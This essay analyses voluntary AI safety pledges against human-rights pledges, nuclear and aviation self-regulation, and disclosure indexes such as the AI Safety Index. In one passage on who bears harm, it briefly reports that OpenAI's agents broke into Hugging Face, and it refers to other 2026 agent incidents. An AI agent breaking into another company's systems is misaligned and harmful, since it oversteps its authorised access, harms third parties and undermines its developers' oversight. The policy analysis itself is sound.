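Wildeford also defends pledges as a way to find out which rules work. Legislators regulating a new technology have to guess which dangers will matter and which safeguards will help, and a bad guess can stay in law for decades. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which a full environmental review can take more than four or five years and delay the clean-energy projects that environmentalists want. If companies have already tried a practice voluntarily, legislators can see whether it is workable before they impose it on everyone.

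He offers aviation as a model, in which airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and the government later built formal regulations on them. But Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when American airlines had barely begun to carry passengers, and industry leaders had asked for it. The act led to federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. So aviation supports the claim that companies and regulators can build standards together, but it doesn't show that a long voluntary period has to come first.

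Human-rights practice offers a closer parallel. Companies began to assess their effects on human rights under the voluntary Guiding Principles, and such assessments now play a role in the EU's Digital Services Act, as Tech Policy Press' *The Promise and Perils of Human Rights for Governing Digital Platforms* notes. But legislators can learn from a trial only about the measures companies tried. Three years of AI pledges have shown that developers can write frameworks and run tests. The pledges are much weaker evidence on whether a rule against releasing a dangerous model would work, because showing that requires a case in which a company reaches its own threshold and obeys the rule even though doing so seriously hurts the company.

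A pledge may have legal force even if no legislature adopts it. When an injured person sues a company for negligence, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, often by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford, drawing on work by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, argues that a safety practice that starts as a pledge and becomes common in the industry can help set that standard. A developer that skipped the practice, perhaps even one that never signed the pledge, would then find it harder to defend itself.

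This is a good answer to the claim that breaking a pledge carries no penalty, but it has limits. Somebody has to suffer harm first and then trace it to the developer's carelessness. A careless company may also be able to defend itself by showing that its competitors do no more than it does. And lawyers who worry about lawsuits will probably advise their companies to make vaguer promises.

### A model in which pledges work

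These benefits don't remove competitive pressure. Allison-Hope and colleagues observe that one company's decision not to release an AI system doesn't necessarily help if another company releases something similar. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) studied whether pledges could help with this too. They used evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing well.

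The players are teams racing to dominate some field of AI. Each team either takes safety precautions, which slow it down, or skips them and risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings. The first team to finish takes the prize, and teams that finish together share it.

Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast but carries a 50% risk of disaster, and that the prize is worth 100 to a team that wins at the safe speed. A faster winner earns 1.5 times as much, because the model counts winnings per unit of time. If we ignore the smaller costs and earnings along the way, a team can expect the following:

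| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Team takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Team skips precautions | 75 | 37.5 |

A team earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. So both teams skip them and earn 37.5 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had taken precautions.

More generally, suppose a team that skips precautions works *s* times as fast as a careful team and runs a risk *r* of disaster. Two careful teams do better than two careless ones if *r* > 1 − 1/*s*, which is about 33% in the example. But careful teams prevail through imitation only if *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%. Above that threshold, a team that is equally likely to face a careful or a careless rival does better by being careful. Between 33% and 78%, the race makes teams careless, which leaves them all worse off than if they had all been careful.

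A regulator could punish every team that skips precautions, but Han and colleagues think this goes too far when the risk is low. At a 10% risk, two careless teams earn 67.5 each, so forcing both to slow down and earn 50 would waste some of the technology's benefit. They propose letting teams choose whether to commit to safety, and punishing only those that commit and then break their word. Either the other teams or an institution can impose the punishment, which slows the offender down. They found that these commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario they considered.

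This result depends on punishment, because without it, signing the pledge changes none of the payoffs in the table. If two teams commit at a 50% risk and one of them cheats, the cheat earns 75 if nobody punishes it. If punishment slows it enough for its honest rival to win, it earns nothing, when it could have earned 50 by keeping its word. Punishment doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. If it follows a breach with probability *q*, the cheat expects to earn 75 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 50 once *q* exceeds one third.

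The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord set no penalties for breaking them, so the model gives no reason to expect either to restrain a developer in a close race. The model does suggest a remedy milder than compulsory safety rules. A government could keep pledges voluntary but penalise companies that break them. Customers could do something similar by writing a developer's safety promises into their contracts.

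Even this might be too lenient for frontier AI. In the model, a careless team that has a disaster loses its winnings, but no one else is harmed. If a disaster could also kill people outside the race, skipping precautions would be worse for society at much lower levels of risk, and letting a team decline to commit would be much harder to justify.

### How long pledges can stand in for law

Wildeford defends pledges but shares several of these worries. He describes the same competitive trap and concludes that it calls for government regulation. He also doubts that AI will allow the usual slow progress from voluntary practice to law. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam in the town of Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but a worldwide AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. He calls pledges "a beginning rather than an end" and wants governments to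 build enough technical expertise to step in.

Tewari and Hickok similarly list what international AI governance lacks, including binding enforcement and an independent institution to check whether companies and countries keep their commitments. Neither essay gives a date by which laws should replace pledges. That makes the defenders' position hard to test, because they can claim that almost any pledge that hasn't yet led to a law eventually will.

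## How far the human-rights record applies to AI safety

The human-rights record is good evidence about AI safety pledges only to the extent that both face similar conditions. Their conditions differ in at least five ways, and some of the differences favour the AI pledges. Aviation and nuclear power are more like frontier AI in some of these respects, and their voluntary safety bodies have a much better reputation than GNI.

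### Who gets hurt

A human-rights pledge often protects people who live far from the company's headquarters and have little influence over it. When Yahoo gave Shi Tao's data to the Chinese authorities, for example, he went to prison and Yahoo's American customers lost nothing. By contrast, if a frontier model helped somebody make a pathogen, the pathogen could kill the developer's own customers, staff and neighbours.

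The pessimists' comparison of a promise's cost with the expected loss from getting caught leaves this out. A company that would itself suffer in an accident keeps its promise when

*C* < *p* × *L* + *a* × *H*

Here *a* is how much breaking the promise adds to the chance of a serious accident, and *H* is what the accident would cost the company.

In the earlier example, a developer could avoid a $100 million delay by releasing a dangerous model, and expected to lose $60 million from getting caught. Suppose an accident would also destroy the company, which is worth $20 billion. If the release adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of an accident, the developer expects to lose another $100 million, or $160 million in all, so it holds the model back. But if its executives believe the release adds only 0.1 percentage points, they expect the company to lose $80 million in all, so they release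 the model.

A lot therefore depends on whether executives estimate the danger correctly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry with many venture-backed startups. He also points out that a company can't lose more than it owns. If the accident would cost society $500 billion, a 0.1% risk means expected damage of $500 million, five times the cost of the delay. The developer still releases the model because it would bear only part of the damage.

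Some accidents would do little harm to the developer. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of a rogue model that attacks another company without directly harming its developer or user, so customers have little reason to demand more safety. OpenAI's agents did roughly this when they broke into Hugging Face. The difference in who gets hurt therefore favours AI pledges mainly for very large accidents, which executives have never experienced and may find easy to dismiss.

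### Whose pressure breaks the pledge

AI developers made their joint promises largely to governments. This should help the AI pledges, because a government that wants a company to keep its word can ask for evidence, buy from a competitor or pass a law. GNI's members promised to resist governments, which therefore had little reason to enforce the pledge. The Chinese government, for example, would not have punished Yahoo for handing over too much user data.

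The disadvantage of making a safety promise to a government is that the government can lose interest in it. If an administration prefers to let AI firms police themselves, as President Trump's does, developers no longer answer to the party they had most reason to fear. A human-rights pledge doesn't depend on any one government in this way, because the rights belong to the users and no official can waive them.

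The pressure to break a safety pledge comes mostly from competitors. Yahoo could at least argue that Chinese law compelled its staff to cooperate, but no law compels a developer to release a dangerous model because a rival is about to release one. A developer should therefore have less excuse for a breach, although competition is harder to escape than an occasional police order. The closest parallel in the human-rights record is probably harm from a company's own business model, which critics think due diligence cannot fix.

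### Whether anyone agrees on the standard

A company that accepts the UN Guiding Principles accepts their definition of human rights rather than choosing its own. Principle 12 takes that definition from the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration and the two main UN covenants) and the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work. *Big Tech Companies’ Obligations under International Human Rights Law* (Shany, 2025) stresses that the responsibility to respect these rights applies wherever a company operates, even if the local government ignores its own duties. Yahoo's critics could judge the company by texts it had no part in writing.

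AI developers have no equivalent and rely on their own frameworks, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes. Even their proposals for regulation leave much of this open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan covered preemption, which means overriding other governments' AI rules, in far more detail than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models.

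This counts heavily against the AI pledges, because outsiders can't prove that a company broke a standard nobody has set. But human-rights law is less precise than the contrast suggests. Shany explains that it developed to restrain states, and that some digital rights, such as the right to move personal data from one service to another, may have no close offline equivalent. The right to privacy also doesn't specify how many days of logs a messaging service should keep. The agreed standard gave critics a common basis for complaint but rarely a clear test of compliance, which is partly why GNI ended up judging good faith.

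### How many companies must cooperate

Only a few companies develop frontier AI. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this as an advantage, because legal oversight of a few firms doesn't require a large new bureaucracy and smaller companies are likely to copy the leaders' practices. The Guiding Principles, by contrast, apply to every business in the world.

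A human-rights promise can do good even if only one company keeps it. An email provider that refuses to hand over a journalist's messages protects that journalist, whatever other providers do. However, a developer that holds back a dangerous AI model may protect nobody if a competitor releases a similar one.

That competitor need not be greedy or dishonest. Trout applies the "unilateralist's curse" to AI, in which the chance that someone takes a harmful step by mistake rises with the number of well-meaning people who can each take it alone. Suppose that a model is too dangerous to release and that each developer able to build it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With five developers who judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With sixteen, the number of organisations that signed the Seoul commitments, it is about 56%. The small number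 of frontier developers is therefore an advantage, but only if nearly all of them cooperate.

### How fast the technology changes

Human-rights pledges also covered fast-moving technology. Shany notes that digital technology develops so quickly that states struggle to time their regulation or judge how new products affect people's rights. But a police request for somebody's emails is much the same now as in 2004, so a GNI member can reuse what it learned from earlier requests.

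AI developers can reuse less from one model to the next. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls an audit before release "a moving target" because AI capabilities change so quickly. A promise to run particular tests on one model may be nearly useless for the next, which gives the company both a good reason and a convenient excuse to rewrite it. On the whole, this makes AI pledges less reliable, but they can be judged sooner because developers release new models much more often than GNI completes a round of assessments.

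### How the nuclear industry came to police itself

Many researchers look for a closer match to AI in industries where a failure can kill people in the company's own country. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that treat the American nuclear and aviation regulators as possible blueprints for overseeing AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, focus instead on what companies in those industries did voluntarily. They argue that industry bodies were key to making both industries safer and that similar bodies could do important work in AI without overburdening developers. They address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they don't expect companies to manage alone.

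The nuclear case began with the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The public and regulatory backlash hurt profits and slowed growth across the American industry. Plant owners realised that any one of them could ruin the reputation they all shared. Trout calls them "hostages of each other", borrowing the title of a book by Joseph Rees. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging information about both began to come out, other plant owners pressed them to settle out of court, protecting the shared reputation by hiding information.

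American nuclear utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It inspects and grades plants, recommends changes and spreads good practice between companies, relying mostly on pressure from other operators. Membership is voluntary, but Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, told him that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

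Peer pressure works better when someone can enforce it. According to Trout, a company must belong to INPO to buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and INPO's inspections affect its premiums. Because the plant owners jointly own NEIL, each has a direct interest in how carefully the others run their plants. The regulator can also revoke a plant's licence. Trout cites a case in which INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the regulator. He adds that the threat of stricter regulation may be crucial to keeping the voluntary system going.

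Financial ties alone didn't lead nuclear operators to set up a joint safety body. In 1975 Congress required all operators to help pay for losses from a major accident at any American plant once the first layer of insurance ran out. But they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only after they saw from Three Mile Island how much an accident could cost.

Safety work also saved the operators money. MIT researchers estimated in 1998 that INPO's work had reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. AI developers get a similar benefit from some safety work, because business customers want agents that stay within their permissions, but developers benefit much less from testing whether a model could help a terrorist.

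The United States has not had another nuclear accident like Three Mile Island, but the government became stricter at the same time, so it is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves. Insurance may deserve less credit than Trout gives it. He works for an AI insurance company, although he says it did not fund his research, and he concedes that Three Mile Island's operator already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer when the accident happened. He takes this as a sign that insurers owned by their customers do better. Sceptics usually object, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, that insurance tends to make companies less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes.

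### What aviation adds

Airlines also share a reputation, because a crash at one can scare passengers away from the others. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises research that found the industry discourages competition on safety standards for this reason.

Aviation companies share information about what goes wrong. The US programme Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools recorded flight data and safety reports. Its participants may not use the confidential data to judge the safety of any one contributor, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. An airline can therefore report a near miss without giving a rival or a regulator evidence to use against it. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) explains that organisations with a formal safety management system must let staff report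 problems voluntarily and without punishment. This arrangement helps companies learn about dangers, but the public learns little from it about which airlines keep their promises.

The government sets the minimum standard and has raised it after disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that aviation standards rose considerably after the Grand Canyon crash of 1956, and finds the same pattern in medicine. American drug companies did not need approval to sell a new drug until after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. But a strong regulator and a shared reputation do not always prevent a company from cutting corners. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 Max because it was losing orders to Airbus, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

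### Which of these conditions exist in AI

Trout thinks AI developers share a reputation much as nuclear operators do, at least for rare catastrophes. But they share it only partly, because they compete for the same customers, and a developer might gain from a rival's accident if customers blame only the rival. American nuclear utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so one company's accident didn't send its customers to another.

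The institutions are much further behind. AI's nearest counterpart to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its members have agreed to share information about flaws in their models, unauthorised access to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. Trout sees the Forum as a possible beginning, with "a very long way to go". An agreement to exchange warnings is much weaker than INPO's system, in which one company's engineers inspect another's plant and the result affects the inspected company's insurance bill.

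Trout doubts that an insurer like NEIL will emerge for AI without government help. He proposes a law requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together. Conventional insurers seem unlikely to provide this coverage, judging by the title of CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

INPO now has trouble attracting companies that resemble AI developers. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, many of them startups, only one belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some told him they might join later, and most have never built a reactor. But they did not go through the Three Mile Island accident, and a former regulator told him that newcomers tend to see INPO as red tape. Meanwhile, the regulator's chair has defended a plan for fewer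 government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If inspections decline while newcomers stay outside INPO, both government oversight and industry self-regulation will weaken.

### Whether the 2026 incidents hurt the whole industry

None of the incidents with AI agents in 2026 was a disaster on the scale that Trout has in mind, but they might still have a similar effect. Three Mile Island killed nobody either, yet it changed the nuclear industry because the public and regulators held every operator responsible.

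The White House Accord is the best sign of something similar in AI, because its demands applied to Google, Nvidia and xAI as well as the three signatories that had disclosed incidents. But a company that already has an internal safety team can probably comply with much of the accord at little expense. For Google, that expense is small compared with what other nuclear operators lost after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

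It is unclear whether customers became warier of all AI developers or just changed suppliers. The insurers' withdrawal could raise costs across the industry, but insurers have reasons to avoid a new and unpredictable risk whether or not an agent breaks into another company. The developers' behaviour suggests that they don't yet think one developer's failure would hurt the others. When Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside evaluators, neither gave a competitor's engineers the right to inspect its work.

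### What would show which comparison predicts better

The next serious AI incident will help show whether human-rights pledges or the nuclear industry is the better comparison. If one developer's model causes harm and its rivals gain customers, those rivals have little reason to pay for a body that polices everyone, and the human-rights record is probably the better guide. If customers put off buying from any developer, or insurers raise premiums for all of them, the nuclear comparison becomes more convincing. Share prices could help distinguish these cases, but only for developers that are listed or have a listed parent company.

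How developers treat one another would be even stronger evidence. A body that works like INPO would have to inspect its members against a common standard and put pressure on any member that refused to fix a serious problem. The accord's signatories are due to adopt minimum standards by 31 January 2027, which will be an early test of whether this is happening. If each of the six companies writes its own standard, the result would resemble the Seoul commitments. A common standard would be a step towards INPO, particularly if the companies also let an outsider compare their results.

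A new law could make the test's results hard to interpret, because companies might improve only to obey it. The test should therefore focus on practices that go beyond what the law requires, as INPO's inspections do. If developers still pay for such checks several years after an incident, when the public has lost interest and a competitor is about to release a better model, the nuclear industry's record will have been a better predictor than the human-rights record.

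## Whether published reports show what companies do

Most people can judge a company's pledge only by what the company publishes about itself. Several research groups score these publications, and journalists, investors and campaigners use the scores to judge how responsibly companies behave. The human-rights scores go back to 2015, long enough to give some idea of how closely publications match conduct. They seem to match it only loosely, and often to lag behind it.

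### How a disclosure score works

Ranking Digital Rights has used 58 indicators since 2020, grouped under governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Each indicator consists of narrower questions, and for each question the researchers give a company 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 if they find nothing, then average the results. The scorecard for 14 digital platforms covered more than 300 aspects of their policies and practices (Ranking Digital Rights, 2022).

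Suppose an indicator on government demands for user data has four questions: whether the company explains how it handles demands, publishes how many it receives, lists them by country, and promises to tell affected users. A company that fully answers the first question and partly answers the second scores (100 + 50 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 37.5%. The next year it publishes a complete count for every country and scores (100 + 100 + 100 + 0) ÷ 4 = 75%. Its score has doubled, but its lawyers may have handed over data just as readily in both years. A company that published nothing would score zero even if it fought every improper demand in court.

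Scores have changed little in recent years. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* reports that none of the 14 platforms earned a passing grade in 2022, and that the biggest average gains came from better disclosure of security practices, such as limits on employees' access to user data. In the next edition for these platforms, three years later, Microsoft led with 50%, the same score as in 2022, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). Most companies improved somewhat and two declined. Two companies had stopped publishing data on how they enforce their advertising rules.

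Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent raised their scores the most, mainly by disclosing more about their governance. Ranking Digital Rights attributes this to a regulatory crackdown by the Chinese government and pressure from international investors. However, all three still published nothing about government demands to remove content, restrict accounts or hand over user data, the kind of demands that led to the creation of GNI.

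### Twitter's first place in 2022

Twitter came first in the 2022 scorecard with 56%, largely because it scored well on freedom of expression, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Digital Rights*. The company had detailed content policies and published data on how it moderated users' posts. The scorecard covered policies active on 1 November 2021.

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. About a week later, the company dismissed roughly half its staff. Shannon Raj Singh, its human-rights counsel, announced on 4 November that Twitter had cut the entire human-rights team. Twitter still ranked first in the scorecard after losing the staff responsible for making sure it respected human rights.

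The score was right about what Twitter had published a year earlier. Ranking Digital Rights had also noted Musk's bid on Twitter's 2022 report card and promised to follow what happened. But a disclosure score can't show how easily a new owner could dismiss the staff responsible for a policy, or whether he would want to. Both matter at least as much as the wording of a voluntary pledge, because no law stops the owner from dismissing those staff.

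Ranking Digital Rights eventually recorded the decline. By 2025 the company, now called X, had fallen to seventh place, the largest drop in the ranking's history, and had become less transparent, especially about governance. This is evidence that disclosure and conduct are connected. But the new scores came out almost two and a half years after the dismissals, so the latest ranking available in 2023 and 2024 still had Twitter at the top.

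Frontier AI developers could change just as quickly. A safety framework may depend on a small team and a chief executive who listens to that team, and readers would learn little from last year's score if either had left.

### Meta's assessment of its effects in India

Meta's human-rights assessment of India shows how a company can disclose that it carried out an assessment without publishing enough for outsiders to judge it. The company, then called Facebook, commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag in 2020 to assess its effects on human rights in India, where critics blamed it for letting hatred against Muslims spread. Human-rights groups asked Meta to release the full assessment, but in July 2022 the company published only a summary of a few pages in its first annual human-rights report.

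According to the summary, Meta's platforms could be connected to serious harm caused by other people, including incitement to violence. But the assessors reached no conclusion on one of the most important accusations, that Meta's content moderation in India was politically biased. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2020 that a senior Facebook executive in India opposed applying the company's hate-speech rules to a politician from the ruling party.

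Meta said that it was studying the recommendations but didn't commit to carrying them out. Its human-rights director, Miranda Sissons, defended the short format by pointing to UN guidance, which warns companies not to endanger people or reveal legitimate commercial secrets when they report on human rights. Activists who speak to an assessor in India may face retaliation, but Meta could have removed their names and other identifying details. In 2018 it had published an outside assessment of its role in Myanmar, where the people interviewed were not much safer.

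From the summary, a researcher could reasonably conclude that Meta assesses its effects on human rights, but couldn't check what Meta did about each recommendation. The same problem could arise with AI developers, which often publish a short account of a safety test and withhold the details for security reasons.

### How companies scored on their White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* to check companies against the 2023 White House commitments. Seven companies made the commitments first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each using words from the commitments, and scored each company yes or no on every indicator.

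A company received a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers used material available by the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. They disagreed partly because the commitments contain vague phrases such as "protecting children".

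The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple had the lowest, 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each commitment vary even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
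| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, apparently because it scores the data company Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. Either would be the lowest average, and at least ten companies scored zero.

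The top result should also be read with care, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received credit for marking content they didn't produce. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the dangers named in the commitments, and only those two showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

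A zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, so the 53.3% does not show that companies kept about half their promises. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and explaining exactly how they guard their model weights may help someone steal them.

Suppose that 12 of the 16 companies guard their weights well, but only five of the 12 publish how. The average score across the 16 would be 31%, although 75% of them had kept the promise. Now suppose that only two companies guard their weights well and three others merely claim to. Five companies again receive credit, so the average is still 31%, but only 12.5% have kept the promise. A score based on public documents can't distinguish these cases.

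A company can also earn a point while doing something that undermines the promise. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The same encryption protects users' privacy, so a human-rights group might well praise it. Giving credit for any constructive step made the scoring more consistent, but the score did not measure Meta's overall effect on children.

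The scores also don't show that the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. Signing early could also have made companies work harder, but both groups had more than 15 months to act. The researchers recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment, particularly what they would not have done without it.

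### Two broader indexes of AI developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities run, covers more than safety. Its 100 indicators cover how companies build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

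The 2024 rise in scores came without much evidence of better conduct. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024), the researchers had started asking companies to submit reports, and each company newly disclosed information on about 16 indicators on average. Several companies clarified that they didn't use human labour to create training data. This was useful to know, but disclosing it presumably didn't change how they trained their models.

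The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators and made some of them stricter. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, which Stanford University (2025) highlighted, therefore reflect changes in both the companies and the test. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

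The large developers' results depend heavily on what the researchers ask. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked among the top six companies on the White House commitments but in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank and have little reason to aim for a very high one. If so, rankings can get a secretive company to publish a bit more, but they lose their influence once the company is no worse than its competitors.

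The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, takes in a wider range of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Besides company documents, the evidence includes news reports, answers to a survey and how models perform on outside safety tests. Seven experts then assign grades, using their own judgement about which indicators matter most. The overall grades in the Summer 2026 edition, with 4.3 as the highest possible score, were:

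| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

One area, "current harms", focuses on outcomes such as test results and safety incidents, so comparing its grades with those for published safety frameworks gives a rough idea of whether companies' conduct matches their documents. The two grades match for Anthropic, at the top with a B- for both, and for Mistral, with an F for both. But Meta received a C- for its framework and a D- for current harms, while Alibaba Cloud, which has no published framework, received a D- for frameworks and a C- for current harms. Nine companies are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the current-harms grade also covers other matters, such as military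 work.

Overall scores can also rise while promises become weaker. The 2026 edition gives Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta slightly higher scores than the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) did, but it criticises all four for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development near a danger threshold. The comparison is imperfect because the indicators and the panel changed somewhat, but it shows how a company can make up for abandoning a major promise by doing better on several minor ones.

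Some of the grades reflect the institute's own priorities. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit companies that let users download and modify their models. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, didn't answer the survey. The institute admits that it can't independently verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

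### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Even a complete and truthful report is less useful if it comes out after the public has started using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and soon made it available to free users. It did not publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until 16 April.

Before the card appeared, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental. She said that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google did as she said, publishing the card about two months before general availability. But for three weeks, anyone could use the model while nobody outside Google could check the safety tests. When the card came, Wildeford complained that it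 was sparse.

Whether Google broke a promise depends on what counts as a release. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models it released to the public, but the text set no deadline and did not mention experimental versions. Google's distinction between experimental and final releases has some logic, because a company may change an experimental model before its final release. The distinction is less persuasive once the public can use the model, because an experimental model can do just as much harm as a final one.

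Most disclosure scores would not capture late publication. The indicator that Wang and colleagues use for reporting safety evaluations is a yes or no, without a date, so a card published three weeks late would earn the same point as one published on the day of release.

### Why defenders still want companies to publish

Defenders of voluntary disclosure can accept all this and still argue that past disclosures give critics a standard for judging companies. People noticed the missing model card because Google and its competitors had made such cards normal. AI21 Labs had published its energy use the year before, so researchers could tell that it had become more secretive. X's fall in the ranking was visible only because Twitter had once disclosed so much.

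Campaigners use the scores. In July 2022 Access Now wrote to all 14 companies in that year's scorecard and asked them to act on one of its main recommendations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now & Ranking Digital Rights ask for improvements*. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kogen, who reviewed internal documents from Ranking Digital Rights and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups. Kogen found that the 2018 ranking gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could adapt to their own campaigns. This is evidence that scores help campaigners, but it does not show that the campaigns change companies.

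Publication should also make a broken promise easier to detect. The developer in the earlier example kept its promise only if the chance of getting caught exceeded 50%. A precise public promise with regular reports on it could raise the chance above that level, while a vague promise would raise it much less.

Publishing also makes a company easier to criticize. A developer that publishes a detailed safety framework gets bad press when it weakens a clause, and a developer can avoid this by publishing nothing. Indexes reduce this disadvantage by giving low marks to companies that don't publish. But a company that cares little about its marks can ignore the index, and the decline in participation from 74% to 30% suggests some may be doing so. Disclosure is therefore least useful with the companies that most need watching, and most useful when customers or governments expect it.

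### How to test whether disclosure tracks conduct

Researchers could largely settle the disagreement by pairing each disclosure indicator with an action that someone other than the company observes. Some possible pairs are:

| What the company publishes | What researchers would check |
|---|---|
| It tells users when a government demands their data | Whether people whose data appears in court records received a notice |
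| It assesses human-rights risks before entering a country | The dates of the assessment and the launch, and what changed in between |
| It reports safety tests for new models | The number of days between public release and the report |
| It pays outsiders who find flaws in its models | How it responds when researchers report real flaws |
| It limits access to model weights | How many people can actually copy the weights, according to an outside evaluator |

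Suppose researchers check 50 companies that claim to follow a practice and 50 that publish nothing about it. If 40 of the first group and 15 of the second follow it, the claim is informative. If the numbers are 30 and 28, the claim is nearly worthless as evidence, however good the company's score. The researchers would have to choose the cases themselves, because a company could otherwise show them only its best ones.

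This would show whether disclosure is a sign of good conduct, but not whether it causes it, since a company that already behaves well has less to hide. To find out, researchers could follow the same companies for several years and see whether their conduct improves after they start to publish more. An organisation that runs an index with 100 indicators could also run an experiment, in which it chooses 50 indicators at random, publicises companies' results on those for two years, and checks conduct on all 100. If publicity improves conduct, companies should improve more on the 50 indicators they know are being publicised than on the other 50.

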